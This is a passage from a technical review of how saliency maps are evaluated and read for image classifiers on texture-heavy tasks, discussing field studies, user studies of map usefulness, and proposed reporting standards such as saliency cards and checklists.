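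For two models $A$ and $B$, the possible results suggest different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each map scores well on its own model and poorly on the other | The models rely on different regions |
| $A$'s map scores better on $B$ than $B$'s own map does | The method works less well on $B$ |
| Both maps score well on both models | Several regions are sufficient, and each map shows some of them |

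These tests have the usual weaknesses of insertion scores. Maps from ConvNeXt scored much lower on older CNNs, which could mean that the older networks need other regions or that they perform poorly on partly blank images. Two copies of $A$ should go through the same test first, to show how much their maps differ on it.

The most direct check is to cover the same regions of the same images for both models and compare how their probabilities change, which doesn't require a saliency method. If the changes are similar but the maps differ, the saliency method is the likely cause. If the changes also differ, the models probably do too. Another option is to run the planted-signal test described earlier, with random labels and one informative artefact, on both architectures. Both models then have to use the same artefact, so a saliency method that finds it in only one of them has failed on the other.

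Covering regions of a cloth image shows very little, so the changes have to affect the whole image. One can remove the colour, blur the fine threads or enlarge the weave, and compare how much each change lowers the two models' probabilities. This comparison also requires retrained copies of each model, since one copy may rely on colour and another on the threads.

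## How maps have been read in texture-based tasks

Researchers in forestry, medicine, remote sensing and image forensics use saliency maps on tasks where texture matters. They rarely know which evidence their classifiers use, so they judge a map by its appearance, an expert's opinion or a removal test.

### Wood fibres and crops

The most detailed comparison is in *Challenging the Black Box* (2024). Nieradzik, Stephani and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on two datasets. One contains microscope images of hardwood fibre material from nine species, which ConvNeXt had identified about as well as human experts in an earlier study. The other contains drone photographs of winter wheat and rye under seven fertiliser treatments, on which the network was about 75% accurate.

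Wood anatomists were able to mark the key features in 270 microscope images because people identify wood by local structures, such as the vessels that carry water. The crop task is closer to a global texture task, since leaves and soil fill the whole photograph and no single object shows the treatment.

The study compared five methods, two of which are variants of Grad-CAM. Score-CAM weights each channel by its effect on the network's confidence, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ adds noise to the input of Grad-CAM++. The table gives the average Pearson correlations between the wood maps.

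| | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Expert marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | | | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Score-CAM | | | | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | | | | | 0.01 |

The mean correlation between maps from different methods was 0.17 on wood and 0.10 on about 300 crop images. Without Smooth Grad-CAM++, which seemed to show only noise in one example, the wood mean rises to 0.26. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM agreed most, but both add up the same late feature maps, which explains some of their agreement.

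Nieradzik and colleagues found the disagreement between maps on wood surprising because experts agree on which features matter. The crop result is harder to interpret because the maps can all be correct and still have a correlation near zero if the evidence is spread evenly across the field.

The paper also reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and at most 1. It averaged 0.05 on wood and 0.06 on crops. The paper takes these values as further evidence of weak agreement, although values so close to 0 could also suggest strong agreement. Neither interpretation is safe without knowing what divergence to expect by chance. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a divergence of only about 0.15, and two mostly dark maps would have less.

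The table gives the removal scores (lower is better for deletion, higher for insertion).

| Map | Wood: deletion | Wood: insertion | Crops: deletion | Crops: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Score-CAM | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
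| Expert marks | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | – |

On wood, the plain gradient had the best deletion score and Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, which is the usual pattern when a sharp map is compared with a smooth one. On crops, Grad-CAM had the best score on both metrics. The comparison didn't include a random map, so it's unclear how much of the gradient's good deletion score on wood comes from scattered black pixels making the images unlike those the network was trained on.

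The expert marks had the worst scores on both wood tests. Nieradzik and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned different features from those the experts use, or that the tests may be unsuitable. Another possible reason is that a hand-drawn mark doesn't rank the pixels inside it, so they may be removed in an arbitrary order.

### Maps for the wrong class

No method was clearly best, so Nieradzik and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a wrong one. On an image of eucalyptus, SmoothGrad highlighted almost the same pixels for "eucalyptus" and "poplar", while Grad-CAM highlighted different regions. On a crop photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted mostly soil for "unfertilised" and plants for the correct treatment, while the plain gradient highlighted plants for both. The researchers consider Grad-CAM's behaviour closer to human reasoning, but acknowledge that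 either method could be correctly showing what the network uses.

Part of this contrast may come from how the methods treat signs. Suppose two classes have opposite logits, $S$ and $-S$, and three cells contribute 3, −2 and 1 to $S$.

| | Map for $S$ | Map for $-S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Positive part only, as in Grad-CAM | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 |

When a classifier's two logits are exact opposites, saliency maps that use absolute values are always identical for the two classes, while Grad-CAM maps never overlap. The detector of AI-generated art in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) has one logit $z$ for "AI" and $-z$ for "human", so its Grad-CAM maps for the two classes must highlight different cells, whatever it has learned. The paper uses these maps only as qualitative illustrations. With nine species, the logits aren't exact opposites,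 so the effect should be weaker.

Other researchers have been reassured when maps for different classes overlap. In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small CNN to identify 20 tree species from photographs of bark. When the network misclassified an image, the Grad-CAM maps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. They concluded that the network had used the right part of the image but failed to distinguish the species. This is plausible, but the maps would also overlap if Grad-CAM highlighted any strong texture, regardless of class.

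### Solar cells, sand dunes and deserts

An image can contain a texture that the classifier doesn't need. Mohanty, Maruf and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning approaches for automatic defect detection in photovoltaic systems*, trained a small CNN to distinguish two types of silicon solar cell in images of the infrared light the cells emit. Polycrystalline cells have irregular dark patterns caused by the boundaries between crystals. They also have square corners, while monocrystalline cells have cut-off corners. The network classified all 525 test images correctly, and either the texture or the corner shape might have been enough to do this.

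SHAP highlighted the corners for both monocrystalline and polycrystalline cells. LIME highlighted them for monocrystalline cells but showed no clear region for polycrystalline ones. Grad-CAM highlighted the corners and also a prominent hot spot along the left edge, which Mohanty and colleagues could not interpret. They explain that Grad-CAM shows where activation is high, and that these areas may not determine the prediction.

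A more specific reason may be that the network passes its last grid, as 7,200 separate numbers, to a fully connected layer instead of averaging over positions. In such networks, Grad-CAM can highlight cells that the later layers ignore.

The network probably relied on the shape of the corners rather than the crystal pattern. Covering the corners in every image with the same colour would test this. If the network could still tell the two types apart, the pattern alone would be sufficient.

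Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, applied occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM to a VGG16 that classified 826 images of eight kinds of terrain feature, with a test accuracy of 88%. On an image of sand dunes, occlusion and Integrated Gradients highlighted the dunes, while Grad-CAM highlighted the area around them. Over the whole dataset, by their count, Integrated Gradients correctly highlighted the important regions in 87% of images, occlusion in 81% and Grad-CAM in 58%.

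"Correctly" here means that the map highlighted what a person would consider important. The study doesn't test whether VGG16 recognised the dunes themselves or the land around them. Hsu and Li recommend combining several methods to cross-check the results, but two of their three methods may favour bright ground because both represent missing input as black (Occlusion with a black patch, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline).

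Integrated Gradients gave a clear focus in 50% of 152 images where the target had little contrast with its surroundings, such as an iceberg tongue in front of a glacier. Occlusion did so in 82% and Grad-CAM in 78%. However, if the network recognises ice by its texture, scattered highlights could be correct and a clear focus could be misleading.

*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) found saliency maps of deserts much harder to interpret than those of rainforest, where rivers and the edges of water stood out. It suggests that saliency maps are less reliable over uniform land, but the example images show only that people find them harder to interpret there. A person can recognise a river under a hot spot whether or not the model used it.

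### Do wide maps mean shape or texture?

Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, added smoothed copies of ImageNet photographs to a network's training data. The smoothing reduced texture but kept strong edges. Grad-CAM maps from this network covered larger areas than maps from an ordinary network and included the outlines of objects. Mishra and colleagues took the wider maps as a sign of reliance on overall shape and the narrower ones as a sign of attention to texture.

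In images of cloth or bark, a wide map would have to be read as a sign that the network uses texture rather than shape, because a network that adds up evidence from a repeated texture should have a wide map. Even for objects, a map's width is a poor guide to which of the two the network uses. A network that recognises a leopard by its spots may highlight the whole animal, and one that recognises a bird by the shape of its beak may highlight only the beak.

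Mishra and colleagues have better evidence that their training reduced reliance on texture. Accuracy on sketches, which contain little or no texture, rose from 13.0% to 24.5%. The claim that narrow maps indicate texture rests on visual inspection. It could be tested by checking whether maps are narrower for classes that Burgert and colleagues found to depend unusually strongly on texture, such as bath towels and stingrays, than for other classes.

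A wide map can also count as a sign of quality. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, whose maps covered the whole hand and somewhat beyond, with Grad-CAM++, whose maps covered only the fingers. When only the highlighted region was visible, the network's confidence fell by an average of 54% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Grad-CAM++, and the paper concludes that the sharper maps are less faithful. This score automatically favours wide maps, since a map that is bright everywhere hides nothing and so causes no drop. But Grad-CAM also did better on deletion (0.081 against 0.110, with 0.211 for a random map), which supports the conclusion.

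*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) presents more localised Grad-CAM maps as an improvement for four kinds of tissue, including fat and muscle. A patch of fat can look much the same all over, so a small hot spot isn't obviously better than an even map. The paper supports its claim with deletion and insertion tests on only 10 patches. These tests also compare different classifiers, whose probabilities may respond differently to missing pixels even if the maps are equally good.

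The bark study shows that nearly flat maps are hard to judge consistently. Over 200 images, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.298, compared with 0.342 for a random map, and an insertion score of 0.476, compared with 0.354. Ali and colleagues call this modest advantage the expected signature of a texture classifier, because the evidence is spread over the trunk. Spread-out evidence does make the difference small, but a poor map has the same effect. The deletion scores of individual images also had a standard deviation of 0.154, more than three times the average difference between Grad-CAM and the random map.

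The map for one species, a palm, was nearly uniform, and they call it degenerate. If the evidence is spread evenly across the palm's bark, this could be the most accurate of the 20 maps. When they randomised the top of the network, the maps also became nearly uniform, which they count as a successful sanity check. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies diseases of vegetable leaves, also counts uniform maps as degenerate, although it suggests that its network gathers evidence over the whole leaf.

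Ali and colleagues also conclude from the maps that their network relies on bark and not on the background. A direct check would be useful because they took 10 to 40 photographs of each tree and split the dataset by photograph, so pictures of the same trunk, and possibly the same background, appear in both the training and test sets. Covering the trunk and measuring the remaining accuracy would show how much the background can contribute.

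### Generated photographs

An AI-generated photograph may contain faint statistical traces across the whole frame. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors for fake photographs in online product reviews, using stricter tests than most field reports do.

The researchers compared 17 maps with a random one. For each map, they blurred the highest-scoring regions in order, measured the average drop in the detector's logit and subtracted the drop for the random map. They used 200 photographs with local AI edits and 60 fully generated images. The table shows six of the maps, including one that is simply bright in the centre and doesn't use the detector.

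| Map | Advantage on edited photographs | Advantage on generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| Bright centre | 0.037 | −0.058 |

Twelve maps did significantly better than random on edited photographs, and eight did on generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM significantly beat random on either kind. On generated photographs, Grad-CAM and the bright centre were significantly worse than random.

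If the evidence were spread evenly across a generated photograph, no order of removing regions would work much better than another. So it seems that some regions are more informative to this detector than others, or that blurring affects some regions more. A simple preference for detailed areas doesn't explain the result, since a map made by an edge detector did no better than random.

The ranking also depended on the detector and on what replaced the removed regions. An earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map outperformed random on it. On that detector, replacing regions with the mean colour instead of blurring them turned one family of methods' advantage into a disadvantage. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the final detector. They note that blurring may favour occlusion, which used blur to make its maps.

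Occlusion did far better on the removal test than a map that was bright at the centre, but it overlapped less with the edited area, scoring 0.256 against 0.462. Edits, especially large ones, tend to be near the centre, so a map can score well on overlap without using the detector.

The study's clearest finding about what a detector used came from converting image files, not from a saliency map. One detector had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9999. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had relied largely on the file format. Compression leaves traces over the whole image, so a hot spot on a map would have been a poor way to discover this.

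Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EviDet*, build a map into their detector. They distinguish artefacts, which are visible traces of manipulation, from evidence, which is artefacts that demonstrably support the prediction. They train the detector so that keeping the highlighted patches preserves the "fake" verdict and suppressing them weakens it. This ties the map to the detector's behaviour, but it also discourages uniform maps, because a uniform map makes the kept and suppressed versions identical, so they can't produce different verdicts. Training therefore pushes the map to favour some patches even when the traces are uniform.

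### What field reports can establish

A field report can show that methods disagree on real data, or that a map does better than a random one on a particular network and test. It can't show which map is correct unless we know independently what the network used. Its success rates may not apply to other textures, and agreement with experts shows only that a map is plausible.

Published maps are also a biased sample. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two types of white blood cell with 95% accuracy. They tried several saliency methods but left out the results, partly because the difference between the classes was so abstract that they couldn't tell whether the maps made sense. If others do the same, maps that nobody could interpret will be underrepresented in the literature.

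Maps from different architectures are also hard to compare when they were made with different methods. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026), a paper on classifying crystals by the peaks in their diffraction patterns, reports that transformers attended to small peaks as well as large ones, while a CNN concentrated on the tallest. The transformer maps show attention and the CNN map was made with Grad-CAM, so the difference could come from the methods. The paper presents the comparison as only suggestive.

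Removal tests add evidence about a network's behaviour, but they need a random control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested four networks on maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, using only images that all four classified correctly. A small vision transformer scored 0.216 on deletion and 0.711 on insertion, while the CNN DenseNet121 scored 0.554 and 0.518. If both tests used the same fill, a random order would score the same on each on average, so the DenseNet121 maps were probably no better than random.

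Choosing what to fill a removed region with requires knowledge of the field. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven methods on breast MRI scans and found that their ranking may depend on how the test alters the image. For microscope slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) requires a removal test before anyone claims that a highlighted region drives the output. It advises against solid colours and suggests options such as blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue. Neighbouring tissue suits a single abnormal gland better than a patch of uniform muscle, where the fill would look much like what was removed.

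## How people read saliency maps, and proposed reporting rules

In most field reports, a researcher infers something about the classifier from a saliency map. User studies measure how often such inferences are right. Participants usually have to predict the classifier's output, because someone who understands a classifier should be able to do so.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. Each photograph came with 12 similar ones and the network's prediction for each. Half the participants also saw an LRP map of each of the 12 examples, but no one saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about.

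People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. They could have suspected this from the examples, where the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12.

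Participants did worst on the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they answered correctly for 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that maps do little to explain misses. A map highlights evidence that is present, and when the network misses a cat there is usually little to highlight.

Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants what the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into features with a location, such as ears, legs or an outline, and general attributes, such as colour, background or contrast. Features with a location made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without. People without maps mentioned colour and background more often. But these are shares of each person's answers, so a rise in one kind requires a fall in the other. The researchers leave open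 whether the maps made people overlook colour or only gave them more body parts to name.

The coding scheme classed an animal's fur as a feature with a location, and the overall texture of an image as a general attribute. In a close-up of cloth, almost everything a classifier could use would be a general attribute.

A larger study separated learning from testing. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people, who first studied images together with the classifier's answers and maps, then predicted its answers on new images without maps. One group trained without maps. Another trained with maps computed from the image alone, which mark whatever tends to catch the eye. Each of the three tasks had two possible answers:

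- Huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the snow or grass in the background.
- Two types of leaf that are hard for non-experts to tell apart.
- A selection of ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier got wrong.

The table shows how often participants predicted the classifier correctly, averaged over three sessions.

| Training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
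| No maps | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Input gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM helped most on the first task and had the lowest score on the third. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, although Grad-CAM has a slightly higher simple average over the three tasks. None of the faithfulness scores they tried predicted which methods would help. Measures of a map's complexity, and of how hard it is to tell what feature the map points to, predicted the failures better.

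Snow and grass are textures, so the first task shows that a saliency map can reveal when a classifier relies on a texture. This works because the snow and the wolf are in different parts of the photograph. If snow filled the photograph, the map would have no such contrast, and a person would have to work out whether the classifier was using the snow's colour, grain or brightness.

### Believing wrong answers

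In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied people who use explanations to decide whether to accept a prediction. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, using photographs of birds and images from ImageNet. In one task, participants saw a prediction and its map, without the class name, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct.

| Images and method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Difference |
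|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions in all four rows. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the study had no group without maps, so some of this acceptance may reflect a general tendency to agree. The last column matters more for comparing methods, and its order reverses between the two sets of images. Participants varied so much that the two small differences could easily be due to chance.

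In a second task, people saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier was right, people chose correctly for 71.2% of the birds with Grad-CAM and 45.6% with BagNet. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 26.4% and 32.0%, so the maps were least useful for catching errors.

The BagNet results are particularly discouraging because its maps are exact, and finding its prediction only requires choosing the map with the most red. When BagNet was right, people found its prediction for 50.4% of the birds and 46.8% of the ImageNet photographs. Adding up colours by eye is hard, and it would be harder on cloth, where the maps for four classes could all be evenly tinted and differ only slightly in shade.

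Localisation scores had no meaningful relationship with people's choices in either task. Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplified some explanations for participants, which makes comparisons between methods unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE, arguing that ratings of vague qualities on fine scales are unreliable. This criticism mainly concerns methods that compare an image with stored patches from the training set, and it casts less doubt on the results for Grad-CAM and BagNet.

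### The best scores and the most useful map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency methods using questionnaires, tests of ability and mathematical scores. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with saliency maps and estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 was on that class. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

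| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of saliency in the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Change in the map after a small change to the image | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |

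Kares and colleagues preregistered a prediction that Guided Backpropagation would do best with users. It came first on four of the seven mathematical scores in their study, but people made better accuracy estimates with Grad-CAM than with Guided Backpropagation or LIME. On single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not Guided Backpropagation. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups, so asking people which maps they liked would not have revealed these differences.

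The differences between groups are small, and every group saw maps, so the study can't show that any of the three methods helped. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have had an error rate of about 25%, well below that of any group. The maps were also presented differently, with Grad-CAM laid over a clearly visible photograph, LIME over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation shown alone, although everyone also saw the original photographs.

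Kares and colleagues then checked whether better scores went with better accuracy estimates within each group. Lower deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as did more saliency on the object for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Other relationships were reversed. For example, with LIME, classes with better insertion scores had worse estimates, and with both Grad-CAM and LIME, people estimated accuracy better when the maps were less stable.

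Some of these surprises may come from reading the sparseness score backwards. The paper treats a low score as the sign of a concise map, but the software library used in the study calculates sparseness so that a high value means a few pixels hold most of the saliency. Sparseness and entropy, the paper's other measure of conciseness, also rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. If high sparseness means a concise map, Guided Backpropagation has the best result on five of the seven scores, and the two significant sparseness results, for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, fit the expected pattern, with people doing better on more concise maps.

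The statistics also make the links look more certain than they are. Everyone in a group saw the same 12 classes with the same maps, so each score has only 12 different values per method. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so one class whose accuracy was unusually hard to guess could create a link on its own.

Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. That choice would be risky, because Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 randomisation tests and none of the seven scores measures this failure.

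### Choosing between conflicting maps

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees judged disagreement mainly by which features ranked highest (21 people), whether each feature counted for or against the prediction (19) and the order of the top features (18). All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

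In an online survey, 25 researchers and engineers then saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which they would rely on. The explanations concerned a model that used seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict a risk score, not an image. When people saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, they chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

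- One method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because its paper was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for data in tables (23%).

The second reason is the most worrying because an explanation that must match what someone already believes can't reveal that the model does something else.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday practice described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. Of the 14 people who said they encountered the problem in their work, seven had a personal rule, five had no method, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. These responses are reasonable evidence that no common practice existed, but they give a poor estimate of how common each habit was.

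The study also measured disagreement between methods on photographs, using a ResNet-18. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may explain the difference. The choice of methods may matter as much, since KernelSHAP works much like LIME.

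*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective, so developers can control how much the methods disagree. However, two maps that agree because the model was trained to make them agree are not independent evidence about which parts of an image the model uses.

Sarpong and Commey propose investigating the disagreement instead. Under their proposal, researchers first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. They then compare the methods' baselines and how each represents missing features. Next, they rerun each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the difference is numerical error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. Most comparisons of Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients would stop at the first step, because the units differ.

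### Three attempts at common rules

In their 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues sort the 41 groups of metrics by the type of explanation, by how much context the evaluation needs and by seven desirable qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. This helps an author choose a metric and say what it is supposed to measure. The scheme does not specify which qualities a study must test or how good a score has to be.

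Dembinsky and colleagues exclude studies with human participants from their review, though they call them the gold standard for whether explanations help people. They argue for automatic metrics partly because it is hard to tell a faulty map from a faulty model by eye. They argue that judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty map.

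Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a standard information sheet for each saliency method. They derived ten attributes from 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations. Five describe how the method works:

- whether it gives the same map every time
- how much it depends on settings
- whether it needs access to the inside of the model
- how much computation it takes
- how easy it is to say what a score means

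Three more describe how the map responds to changes in the input, the label and the model. The last two describe how people perceive the map, including whether it highlights only what it needs to.

Saliency cards have no overall score, because users want different things. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people who work with saliency maps. A radiologist wanted a method that always gives the same map, since a small shift in the highlighted area could affect a diagnosis. A developer looking for spurious correlations liked the idea of a method that varies from run to run, because it might reveal several sets of features that are each enough for the prediction. The radiologist also worried about default settings, such as a black baseline for Integrated Gradients, because black pixels can carry meaning in an X-ray.

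A card describes a method in general, so it can warn that the baseline matters but doesn't record which baseline a particular paper used. The checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 fills this gap. It asks each study to report ten things:

1. The model and the exact output, such as a logit or a probability.
2. What counts as a feature, and any scaling, smoothing or clipping before display.
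3. The baseline.
4. How the method represents missing features.
5. The path or the sampling scheme.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty.
8. The result of at least one randomisation check.
9. At least one score for faithfulness and one for stability.
10. The known weaknesses that apply.

The second item alone would prevent many misreadings caused by min-max scaling. The items on evidence are looser. In a worked example for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, Sarpong and Commey report an insertion score of 0.74 but don't state the fill, the step size or the score of a random map, so nobody could compare it with another paper's score. They also report that the method passed the cascade of randomised layers, but not which similarity score they used or whether they kept the signs, which had determined the verdict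 on this method in 2018.

| Proposal | Layer of the map | Comparison across models | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembinsky and colleagues' framework | No category | No category | No category |
| Saliency cards | Could appear as a setting | Only whether the method works on any model | No attribute |
| Sarpong and Commey's checklist | Only in an appendix, for methods like Grad-CAM | No item | No item |

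One user interviewed by Boggust and colleagues needed to compare different kinds of model. Under the cards, this is a reason to choose a method that needs only inputs and outputs. Such a method avoids maps from mismatched layers, but maps from retrained copies of one network can differ under any method, and a card has no field for recording how much they differed.

### A standard, or a different map for each question

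The argument for a standard is that readers currently can't see the choices that shape a saliency map. An author can try several methods, layers and baselines and publish the most convincing picture. HIVE suggests that readers tend to believe such pictures, and Krishna and colleagues' survey suggests that practitioners have no agreed way to decide when a second method contradicts the first. Sarpong and Commey present their checklist for authors and reviewers as a proposal, not an adopted standard.

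Boggust and colleagues, by contrast, argue against a universal test of quality. Every saliency map simplifies the model, and what it can acceptably omit depends on its purpose. They object to the words "test", "sanity check" and "axiom" because these suggest that an ideal method could pass everything. The results of Colin and colleagues support this argument, since Grad-CAM was the best choice for finding a background bias but did not help with understanding errors.

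This is a good argument against ranking all methods on one scale, but some failures matter for almost every purpose. A map that stays the same when the model's weights are replaced with random ones can't show what the model learned. The argument also doesn't count against a reporting standard, because the radiologist and the developer both need to know the baseline, the layer and the random seed, even though they need different methods.

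A reporting standard would work better if it first required researchers to state what they want to infer from the map. The first block of Sarpong and Commey's checklist is called "Specifying the Question", but its items cover the model, the features and the baseline, not the intended inference. Suppose researchers compare Grad-CAM maps of knitted cloth from a CNN and a vision transformer and conclude that the transformer uses a wider area of the cloth. They could complete all ten items without naming the layers, training a second copy of either model or checking whether the hot spots are larger than chance variation would produce. If they had to state their conclusion as a question, a reviewer could see that these steps were missing.
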